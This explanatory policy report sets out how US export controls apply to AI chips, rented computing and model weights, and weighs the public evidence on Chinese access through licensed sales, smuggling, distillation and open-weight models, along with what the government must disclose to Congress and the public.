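# US Export Controls on AI: What Is Disclosed About Adversary Access, and Which Capabilities to Target

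## What do US export controls cover, and how do they apply to AI?

United States export controls require a company or person to get a government license before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to a foreign country or a foreign person. A license permits one stated export or series of exports, often with conditions. Since October 2022 the government has applied these controls to the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, mainly to limit what China's military and its leading technology companies can do with them. For 18 days in June 2026 it also restricted two AI models.

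The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls for most commercial goods. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) report *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the act lets the president restrict "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses, to keep exports from adding significantly to another country's military potential. BIS carries out the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which also cover purely civilian items unless another agency has exclusive control of their export. For example, a toaster is subject to the EAR, though it rarely needs a license.

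### A chip on its way to China

Suppose a US company wants to sell Nvidia's H200, a processor for data centers, to a cloud computing company in Shanghai. The guide for exporters, BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, starts from four questions: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. (BIS adds a fifth, about conduct such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project, which seldom matters in an ordinary sale of chips.)

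Exporters look up their item on the Commerce Control List, where every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips are listed under 3A090. The 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment; a D would mean software and an E "technology", which here means technical know-how. Whether a chip falls under this entry depends largely on its speed, measured in a regulatory unit called total processing performance (TPP). Exporters classify their own products, and one who gets the number wrong still needs any license that the correct number requires. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list, such as toasters, go into a catch-all class called EAR99.

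US export controls apply to the H200 even though it is made in Taiwan. One basis is the *de minimis* rule: a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it contains more than a small share of controlled US content. For chips, the foreign direct product rule matters far more. It covers foreign-made items that are the direct product of certain US technology or software, or that are made in a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. Hardly any factory can make an advanced chip without American tools or design software, so the rule covers most of the world's supply. BIS widened it in 2020 to cover any firm that used US technology to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, according to CRS's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The version for advanced computing chips now applies regardless of destination, according to an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster,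 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

The license requirement also depends on the destination. For most items, the exporter checks a country chart, where an X in the relevant cell means that the export needs a license. For advanced chips, the regulations name the destinations. China, Russia and Iran all belong to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. Sellers therefore need a license to export advanced chips to China, and BIS reviews applications under a policy it sets in advance. For most advanced chips going to D:5 countries, that policy is a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers regard as effectively a ban. Since January 15, 2026, however, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has provided for case-by-case review of applications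 to export the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips to China or Macau if the applicant meets a list of conditions.

This more lenient policy covers only exports from the United States. The same chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial. The policy may differ so that the government can collect money from the sales. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% payment to the government, which set out to collect it as an import tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan for testing. ECRA prohibits BIS from charging fees in connection with license applications. CRS calls it debatable whether the tariff complies with that ban, and found no court decision on the question.

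Some controls depend on who the buyer is, regardless of location. BIS keeps a public Entity List of foreign organizations that it considers involved in activities against US security or foreign policy, or at risk of becoming so. Exporters need a license to send these organizations items that otherwise wouldn't require one, and BIS usually refuses it. If the Shanghai company were on the list, that alone would probably prevent the sale. But a listing covers only the organizations that BIS names, so a sister company or a division under new ownership can keep buying. CRS gives the example of Honor, a business that Huawei sold to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. Huawei reportedly moved research teams and advanced design capabilities into Honor, which BIS did not list and which resumed dealing with American suppliers. In September 2025 BIS published a rule to cover affiliates of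 listed firms, then suspended it about six weeks later. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension to January 10, 2027.

For advanced chips, BIS closes part of that gap by considering where the buyer is headquartered. An exporter needs a license to ship these chips to a China-based company's data center in a third country, just as it would to ship them to Shanghai. BIS restated this in June 2026 guidance. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) summarizes the guidance and recommends tracing who ultimately owns a buyer before shipping anything.

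End-use controls require a license because of what the buyer intends to do with an item, even if it is an ordinary item classified as EAR99. They have traditionally covered weapons of mass destruction, and BIS has since added certain supercomputers and chip factories. Whether the controls apply depends on what the exporter knows. BIS (2024) guidance to industry explains that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability of such a use, and that BIS can infer this awareness when someone deliberately avoids the facts, so declining to ask does not protect a seller. Knowledge can still be hard to prove, and CRS counts the knowledge standard among the gaps in the controls because it limits firms' liability for where their products end up.

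### Who decides on the license

The seller now applies to BIS. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application, though BIS commits to deciding without referral where possible. BIS considers the reliability of each party to the deal and any intelligence on them. Under BIS's *Procedures for processing license applications*, the government must resolve an application or refer it to the president within 90 days.

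To apply for a license to export H200 chips to China, the seller must report how many it has shipped to customers in the United States, and certify that the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from American buyers. Its shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers so that no prohibited party uses the chips over the internet, and the seller must give the government a list of remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or have parent companies there. BIS expected the policy change to bring in about 100 more applications a year. These applications give the government a fairly detailed picture of who is getting which chips, at least for licensed sales.

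### Exports that never leave the country

The EAR also cover some transfers inside the United States. BIS's *Export* defines the term to include releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country, which is called a "deemed export". Releasing object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs, does not count. *15 C.F.R. § 734.13* treats a deemed export as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a chip design company in California shows controlled design files to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, it has exported them to China. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* notes that the rule exempts US permanent residents and certain protected groups, such as refugees.

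AI developers employ many foreign nationals. If the government treated a model as controlled technology and made no exception for deemed exports, a developer could need licenses for some of these employees to work on the model.

### Public rules and private letters

BIS can impose a license requirement in two ways. The first is a public rule, which appears in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and binds everyone who handles the item. Anyone can read the rule, object to it and plan around it. But BIS can issue it without first publishing a draft and taking comments, because Congress exempted these rules from that usual requirement. The H200 policy and a November 2026 rule on remote computing both took effect the day they were published, and BIS is taking comments on the remote computing rule afterwards.

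The other way is an "is-informed letter", in which BIS tells a single company that it now needs a license for certain exports. According to BIS, the letter lists the items or activities it covers, BIS's policy for reviewing applications, and how to apply. It can cover items that were not previously controlled. It binds only the recipient, but ignoring it carries the same administrative and criminal penalties as breaking a published rule. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) reports that chip companies received such letters in 2022, before the public rule of October 7 that began the current chip controls.

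The letters are useful because they are quick and let BIS stop a particular shipment without alerting the buyer's associates to what it has noticed. But competitors, customers and most of the public cannot tell what the government has restricted or why. The online law journal Just Security makes this complaint in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, about the unpublished order of June 2026 that cut off foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from two models made by the AI company Anthropic. Earlier letters had mostly dealt with named buyers of chips and chipmaking equipment, and Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

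### Chips, rented computing, weights and access

An adversary can benefit from American AI by buying chips, renting computing power, obtaining a finished model, or just using one, and the law treats these very differently.

The owner of a physical chip can run anything on it for years, and the seller has no easy way to take it back. With *remote computing access*, the customer rents chips in somebody else's data center, often in a third country. Only data crosses the border, and the operator can end the arrangement at any time.

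*Model weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. Weights are a file, so copying them costs next to nothing compared with training. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an *open-weight model*. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell *hosted access*, where customers send requests over the internet and get answers back. With hosted access, the developer can watch for misuse and close a customer's account.

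*Distillation*, which means training one model on the answers of another, blurs the line between having a model and using one. A customer with hosted access can ask a strong model a very large number of questions and use the replies to teach a weaker model some of the same abilities, without the original weights ever leaving the server.

As of December 2026, US export controls cover chips and, since November 19, large-scale remote computing for companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Model weights have no Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) of their own. It is unclear whether hosted access to a model counts as an export.

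Remote computing stayed outside the controls for so long because BIS had put it there. In 2009 it advised that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could thus rent, in a data center abroad, chips that nobody could ship to it without a license. The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), works as an end-use control on the chips inside the data center, and it applies only above a set volume of computing power. (Readers who look it up will find "SI", for "super intelligence", where they expect "AI"; an executive order changed the government's vocabulary.)

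The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced, created an ECCN, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The November rule removed it. If unpublished weights now fall into EAR99 by default, which seems the natural reading, an exporter would still need a license to send them to an embargoed country such as Iran, to most organizations on the Entity List, or for a prohibited use. BIS could also impose a license requirement by sending the developer a letter. Publicly available software and technology, which would include published weights, is outside the EAR, except for some encryption and firearms files. Licensing rules do little to prevent theft, since a thief would not apply for a license.

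Wiley reports that, in older opinions, BIS took the view that a company does not export software by keeping it on a US server and letting foreigners use it remotely, provided they cannot download it and receive no code, license key or controlled technology. Chatbot use largely fits this description, yet the June 2026 order cut off this kind of use. The November rule narrows the older position for rented computing but, in Wiley's reading, does not entirely overturn it.

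### What adversaries get, and what to restrict

There are two main disputes over this policy. The first is how much the government knows about the chips, computing and models that adversaries obtain, and how much of that it must disclose to Congress, companies and the public. The second is which AI capabilities should be controlled, and how narrowly a rule can target them.

The questions of what is disclosed about adversary access and which capabilities to target are hard to answer separately. If a Chinese laboratory releases a model nearly as good as the best American ones, it may have trained the model on smuggled chips, chips bought legally, chips rented in a third country, or Chinese chips. It may also have distilled an American model. An outsider who sees only the finished model cannot tell which of these happened, but the right response depends on it. Smuggling calls for better enforcement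 of the existing rule. Legal purchases suggest that the rule's limits are in the wrong place, and success with Chinese chips would raise the question of what the control still achieves.

After BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips in October 2022, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China, slowing the links between chips to 400 gigabytes a second to stay under the limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. BIS restricted both chips in 2023. Until then, they were legal to export because they fell below the threshold, so more inspectors at the ports would not have stopped them.

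This complaint dates back to at least 2007. According to CRS's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, put export controls in a "high-risk" category that year, partly because the agencies had no systematic way to find out whether the controls worked. The office noted progress on the system in 2017, before there were any controls on AI chips to evaluate.

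What is worth disclosing also depends on what the controls are for. If the aim is to limit China's total computing power, the most useful figures are the number of chips and licenses and the amount of rented capacity. These figures would be much less useful if the danger were one model's skill at breaking into computer networks, because a customer might use that skill through an ordinary paid account.

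## What US AI technology do adversaries obtain, and how is it known?

Nearly all the published evidence on adversaries' access to American AI concerns China, and very little concerns Russia or Iran. Chips can be traced through customs declarations, sales reports and indictments. Rented computing leaves far fewer records, and most of what outsiders know about the use of models comes from the companies that sell them.

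Analysts usually compare chips in H100-equivalents, which are calculated by dividing a chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. This measure understates some chips. For example, the H200 counts as one H100, even though its larger memory makes it better at running big models.

### Chips sold legally

After BIS restricted the H800 in 2023, Nvidia designed a slower chip for China, the H20. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's computing power, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025. That month, the Commerce Department began requiring a license to export the H20 to China. The US lifted the restriction in July 2025, but China then imposed its own, and sales did not resume.

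The records for the H200 are much better because Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in ECRA on November 19, 2026 to release license data on chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000 of these and Alibaba 75,000, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

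Far fewer AI chips have reached China than BIS approved. The approvals run from December 2025 to May 2026, and the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress on July 14 that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, but he did not disclose the number (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

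Deliveries picked up in August, when Beijing began to allow H200 imports case by case. Each buyer's American license covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In practice that meant Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*).

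Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on October 25, all from the Hopper family of chips, which includes the H200. It said in the same announcement that it had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that about 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, and that several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

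These figures do not fit together well. Some of the smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists imply a price of about $25,000 for an H100. At that price, $2.4 billion buys 96,000 chips, while 600,000 chips would cost $15 billion. Because US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, chips in a warehouse there have already been exported. Nvidia or its partners may still own most of the Hong Kong stock and not have booked a sale, or the 600,000 figure may be too high. Nvidia's revenue figure is more reliable, since the company answers to securities regulators for it. A reasonable guess is that about 100,000 H200s had been sold by late October and that fewer were running in mainland data centers. Whichever figure is right, Beijing's import policy limited H200 purchases in 2026 more than American licensing did.

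The buyers also had some influence over the license conditions. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified under oath to Mast and another House chairman on December 2. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026), Kessler and Teter shared draft security conditions with the Chinese companies, which proposed changes.

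### Smuggled chips

The Justice Department has charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations since January 2025, according to its November joint statement with the Commerce Department (Department of Justice, 2026).

In one of the better-known cases, announced in Houston on December 8, 2025, prosecutors described a ring that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. The chips that reached China were probably worth much less. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s for Hao Global, the company at the center of the case, because a plea deal indicates that this many got through. At $25,000 each, they would be worth about $44 million.

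In March 2026, the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced charges in a much larger case, involving servers assembled in the United States that Epoch AI identifies as Supermicro products. The defendants allegedly sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed servers on to China through brokers. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI infers from other passages that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did.

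Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing company that began as a spinoff from a Chinese gaming company, may be a case of similar size. Bloomberg found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the other 50,000 as missing. Most of them seem to be the newer B200, so they would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. But a chip missing from an inventory in Malaysia isn't necessarily in China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

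The official account of the investigation begins in 2024. Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records in May 2025, and in June BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over. All this became public in November 2026, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over personal conduct that included a relationship with Alice Huang. (Nvidia's board reinstated him within two weeks.)

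According to the two departments' joint statement, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in June 2025. Teter testified that this happened in October, after Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia check its Malaysian facilities. If Teter is right, Nvidia had still not cut off Megaspeed four months after federal agents questioned Megaspeed's chief executive. The House Foreign Affairs Committee also highlights Teter's statements that Nvidia can see its server makers' customers, and that it does not automatically tell those server makers when it stops selling to someone. Teter did not know whether fifty missing Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, would have raised concerns at Nvidia.

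On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. The rule does not state that diversion occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that prosecutors had not charged the company as of November 11.

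### How many chips in total?

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Epoch AI calculated it by averaging two estimates of the smuggled total.

The first estimate covers chips leaving legitimate supply chains. The researchers listed public allegations of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected schemes. They assumed that about a quarter of diversion is detected, but considered 10% to 80% plausible (one of the report's footnotes gives 10% to 60%). The resulting estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from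 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The second is based on the gray market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. It assumed there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, which is consistent with newspaper investigations that found 70 to 100 distributors. Sales per dealer are much less certain, and Epoch AI assumed a range from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After allowing for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, it estimated a total of about 700,000, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

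The detection rate matters most in the first calculation, and Epoch AI took it from research on tax evasion, where about 25% of offenses are detected, and corporate fraud, where 33% are, rather than from data on chip smuggling. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about nine-tenths of the list of allegations, and no court has found that either diversion took place. Averaging the two estimates gives a narrower range than either has alone, which makes sense only if their errors are unrelated, but several smuggling cases appear in both.

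Other published estimates are lower but overlap heavily with this one. In 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone; Epoch AI gives the 90% range as 20,000 to 800,000. Grunewald and Fist relied partly on a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though they call these data "patchy and likely unreliable". The newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

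The similarity of the three estimates is less reassuring because two of them depend on the third. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modeled its calculation of the gray market on the CNAS method. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, the other two estimates are probably wrong in the same direction.

Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Such gaps can have innocent causes, because customs offices often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where the shipment is going next. A server made in Malaysia and shipped through Hong Kong can therefore appear in China's imports from Malaysia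 but not in Malaysia's exports to China. Still, a difference this large is hard to dismiss, and it involves the same country where Megaspeed's chips went missing from the inventory.

### Sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad

A Chinese company can also buy chips for a subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia and never bring them to China. BIS guidance dated May 31, 2026 states that sellers need a license for this. There is a dispute over whether they needed one during the year before the guidance.

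The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a license for sales to Chinese firms operating overseas, according to *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute that favors tighter controls. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it didn't clarify whether the license requirement still applied. If the announcement suspended the requirement, the unlicensed sales were lawful. They were illegal if the requirement stayed in force, on the view that declining to enforce a rule does not repeal it.

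FDD has described the sales as both legal and illegal. Its June brief calls the gap a "loophole" but also refers to "unlawfully procured" hardware, and FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) says the suspension allowed the purchases. The guidance doesn't settle the question either. By FDD's account, BIS treats the license requirement as a clarification of existing rules but lets companies keep running chips they bought without a license until further notice. The sales were probably illegal, because the rule stayed in the regulations until November 2026. Prosecuting a seller could still be difficult, since the defense could point to Commerce's own announcement.

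The number of chips involved is unknown. FDD says that orders from Southeast Asia, where many of the subsidiaries are, surged over the same year. But the whole region was building data centers at the time, and many customers were not Chinese. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate also excludes these chips, because it covers only hardware that physically entered China.

### Rented computing

Until November 19, 2026, renting American chips in a foreign data center generally required no license, so BIS had no license applications to count and prosecutors usually had no offense to charge.

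One can at least estimate how much there was to rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from about 20 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon had put on the market from 2022 through 2025. Leaving out sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services brings this down to 16 million. After a further deduction for capacity set aside for the leading American AI laboratories, about 9 million remain. This is a ceiling on what every customer in the world could rent, and China's share might be small. But if Chinese companies rented even a tenth of it, they would have had 900,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling. (The tenth is only an illustration.)

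BIS justified the November rule by warning that rented computing could support military programs, cyber operations, weapons development and disinformation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Better data should follow, because data centers that already serve the affected companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain licenses. But a license application shows how much computing a customer rents and little about what the customer runs on it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government cannot know how China uses computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers, as banks do.

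Rented computing also complicates the smuggling cases. Before the November rule, Megaspeed could legally have kept all of its chips in Malaysia and rented them to Chinese customers, who would have had much the same computing power as if the chips had been smuggled to them.

### Models

The main evidence of distillation comes from American developers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It linked the accounts to the laboratories through IP addresses, data attached to requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to Congress that month.

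Anthropic's count of exchanges is probably accurate, because a developer can see its own accounts. Linking those accounts to a particular laboratory takes more inference, and outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also can't see what the laboratories did with the answers or how much their models improved. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax but only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three laboratories. Those 150,000 answers are unlikely to explain DeepSeek's success, though they may have helped with particular skills.

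Adversaries can benefit from ordinary hosted access to a model without distilling it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organizations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China at the time. The company discovered the campaign because the attackers worked through its servers, but it can report only the misuse it notices.

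Anyone can download an open-weight model, so adversaries don't need to smuggle or distill it. In a paper published in 2024, Chinese researchers, some of them at the Academy of Military Science of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), described a chatbot for military questions that they had built on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Researchers who didn't publish would have left little trace, because a downloaded model runs on the user's own machines and sends nothing back to its developer.

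### What China can build without American chips

The value of this access depends partly on what Chinese companies could do with their own chips. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centers in China. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

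Epoch AI generally sizes data centers from satellite images and public documents. Its researchers use the buildings and cooling equipment to estimate how much power the chips can draw, then convert that into computing power using the efficiency of the chips they believe are inside. The conversion is the least reliable step for a site like Horinger, because satellite images don't show which chips are in the racks. If the racks held Nvidia chips instead of Huawei's less efficient ones, the site's computing power would be higher than estimated.

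The 7% compares single sites, and China could spread its chips over many. The gap in national production is even wider. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, roughly 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million for the United States. Because China's domestic supply is so small, a few hundred thousand smuggled or licensed chips make a large difference to its total.

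### Military use

Under ECRA, the government can restrict chips for their military potential without proving that any reached a weapons laboratory. Still, the case for the controls is stronger if the Chinese military actually uses American AI, and the public evidence that it does is fairly limited.

The most direct evidence comes from the PLA's own purchasing documents. In June 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the PLA had sought advanced Nvidia chips both before and after the controls began. According to FDD's summary of the report, the chips were for units that develop nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks and design war games. FDD adds that the PLA kept buying Nvidia chips even as Huawei processors made up a growing share of those it used. But a purchasing document mainly shows what a unit wanted, and doesn't always show whether a supplier delivered or how many chips the PLA has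 in total.

Critics of the H200 sales also point to the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) notes that the list includes all four buyers that Mast's committee highlighted, which are Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD. The Pentagon added some of them only after BIS had approved their licenses. Alibaba must be one of these, since the Pentagon named it in June 2026 and the approvals end in May. A listing means the Pentagon sees ties between a company and the military, but it does not show that the company uses its H200s for military work. Alibaba and Tencent also have enormous shopping, payment and messaging businesses that could use as many chips as they can get.

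In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), the senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees allege that Commerce approved chip sales to "cutout" companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses. If the allegation is true, BIS would have trouble establishing who uses those chips, whether for military or other purposes.

The public record supports the claim that the PLA wants American chips and has obtained some, but it does not support any estimate of how many. It also does not rule out that a commercial company runs military work on the same machines as its ordinary business, since the military could rent computing power from a Chinese cloud company like any other customer.

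### How far to trust each kind of evidence

Prosecutors have to prove their claims, so court filings are the most specific evidence on smuggling. But they cover only schemes that somebody noticed, and they are slow to appear. BIS had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the public heard of the case.

The license data show exactly what companies requested and what BIS allowed. They omit sales made without a license, and the released records don't confirm deliveries. Nvidia's accounts fill part of that gap, but they report revenue, not who ends up using the chips. Nvidia also has billions of dollars in sales at stake in the question of whether its customers divert chips.

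Commerce has its own record to defend. Its joint statement with the Justice Department credits the "excellent work" of Commerce under Secretary Howard Lutnick and, if Teter's testimony is correct, gets an important date wrong. Mast and the Democrats published their material while calling for tougher controls or investigating the administration. The licenses and sworn testimony are better evidence than the press releases that introduce them.

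Intelligence agencies presumably know the most, but almost none of what they know is public. In April 2026, after a classified briefing by the CIA, the National Security Agency and two departments, two House chairmen accused China of "smuggling, distillation, and remote access of U.S. technology". Their statement, published by the House Intelligence Committee (2026), contains no figures.

AI developers also have a commercial interest, because the Chinese laboratories they accuse of distillation are their competitors. OpenAI is among the companies backing new export control bills in Congress. Their reports may still be accurate, but nobody else has the account records needed to check them.

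Only outside researchers have published totals for smuggling. They show their assumptions, so their work is easier to criticize than a minister's assurance or a classified briefing. Their ranges are wide because they have to guess how much smuggling has gone undetected.

| Route | Best current figure | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| H20s sold before the license requirement | About 220,000 H100-equivalents, 2024 to April 2025 (Epoch AI) | Fairly high |
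| Licensed H200s | More than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips approved (House Foreign Affairs Committee); $2.4 billion in Hopper sales in one quarter (AsiaOne), or perhaps 100,000 chips | High for approvals and revenue; low for chips in use |
| Smuggling | 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million (Epoch AI) | High that it is large; low for the exact total |
| Subsidiaries abroad | No reliable figure | Very low |
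| Rented computing | At most about 9 million H100-equivalents available to all customers; China's share uncertain | Low |
| Distillation | More than 16 million exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Moderate for the exchanges; low for their effect |
| Other hosted access | One reported state-sponsored campaign against about thirty organizations | Low for the total |
| Open weights | Anyone can download them | Complete for access; low for military use |

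## What must the government disclose, and to whom?

BIS holds records that would narrow several of these estimates, including who applied to sell which chips to whom and what its agents found when they visited buyers. The law keeps most of these records from the public but gives a few members of Congress the right to see them. The government may have no records of some kinds of access, because nobody had to ask its permission.

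### Who can read a license file

ECRA's confidentiality clause, in the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, applies to nearly everything BIS learns while running the controls. It covers license applications, licenses, companies' questions about how the rules apply to their products, BIS's answers, and evidence from investigations. BIS must withhold all of this from the public, even when someone requests it under the Freedom of Information Act, unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest.

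Congress has much better access. The clause does not allow BIS to withhold information from Congress or the Government Accountability Office (GAO). BIS must provide any information obtained under the regulations if the chair or ranking member (the most senior minority-party member) of a committee with jurisdiction over export controls asks for it. In practice, the committees that matter most are House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking. Other members of Congress have no such right of their own.

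This is a strong power for a minority party, which usually relies on letters that an agency can ignore. But the clause sets no deadline for BIS to respond and no penalty if it doesn't. It also bars members from disclosing confidential information unless the full committee determines that withholding it is "contrary to the national interest". A ranking member can therefore read a license file without the majority's consent but needs some of its votes to publish it. Mast, who chairs his committee, presumably relied on this exception to release the H200 license data in November 2026.

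ECRA also requires the president to notify the same two committees before amending the EAR, and to explain why. Congress is the main outside check on BIS's export control work, because the act exempts that work from the usual law on challenging agencies in court and from the usual public comment period.

### What the public gets

The public can read BIS's rules and Entity List notices in the Federal Register, and court filings once prosecutors bring a case. BIS also publishes some statistics each year. According to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, it processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, taking 62 days on average. It completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries to verify who had an item and what they were doing with it. All but 54 took place after the item had shipped.

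Readers can learn almost nothing about AI chips from these figures. BIS doesn't break down the applications by country or product, and it reports the number of end-use checks but not how many buyers failed them.

ECRA also requires the annual report to summarize approved licenses for "proscribed persons". In its summary, BIS reports only that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List, while BIS granted 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. That is a drop from about 130 licenses a quarter to about five. Readers can't learn much about chip sales to China from these figures, though, because a Chinese company can buy H200s under license without being on the Entity List.

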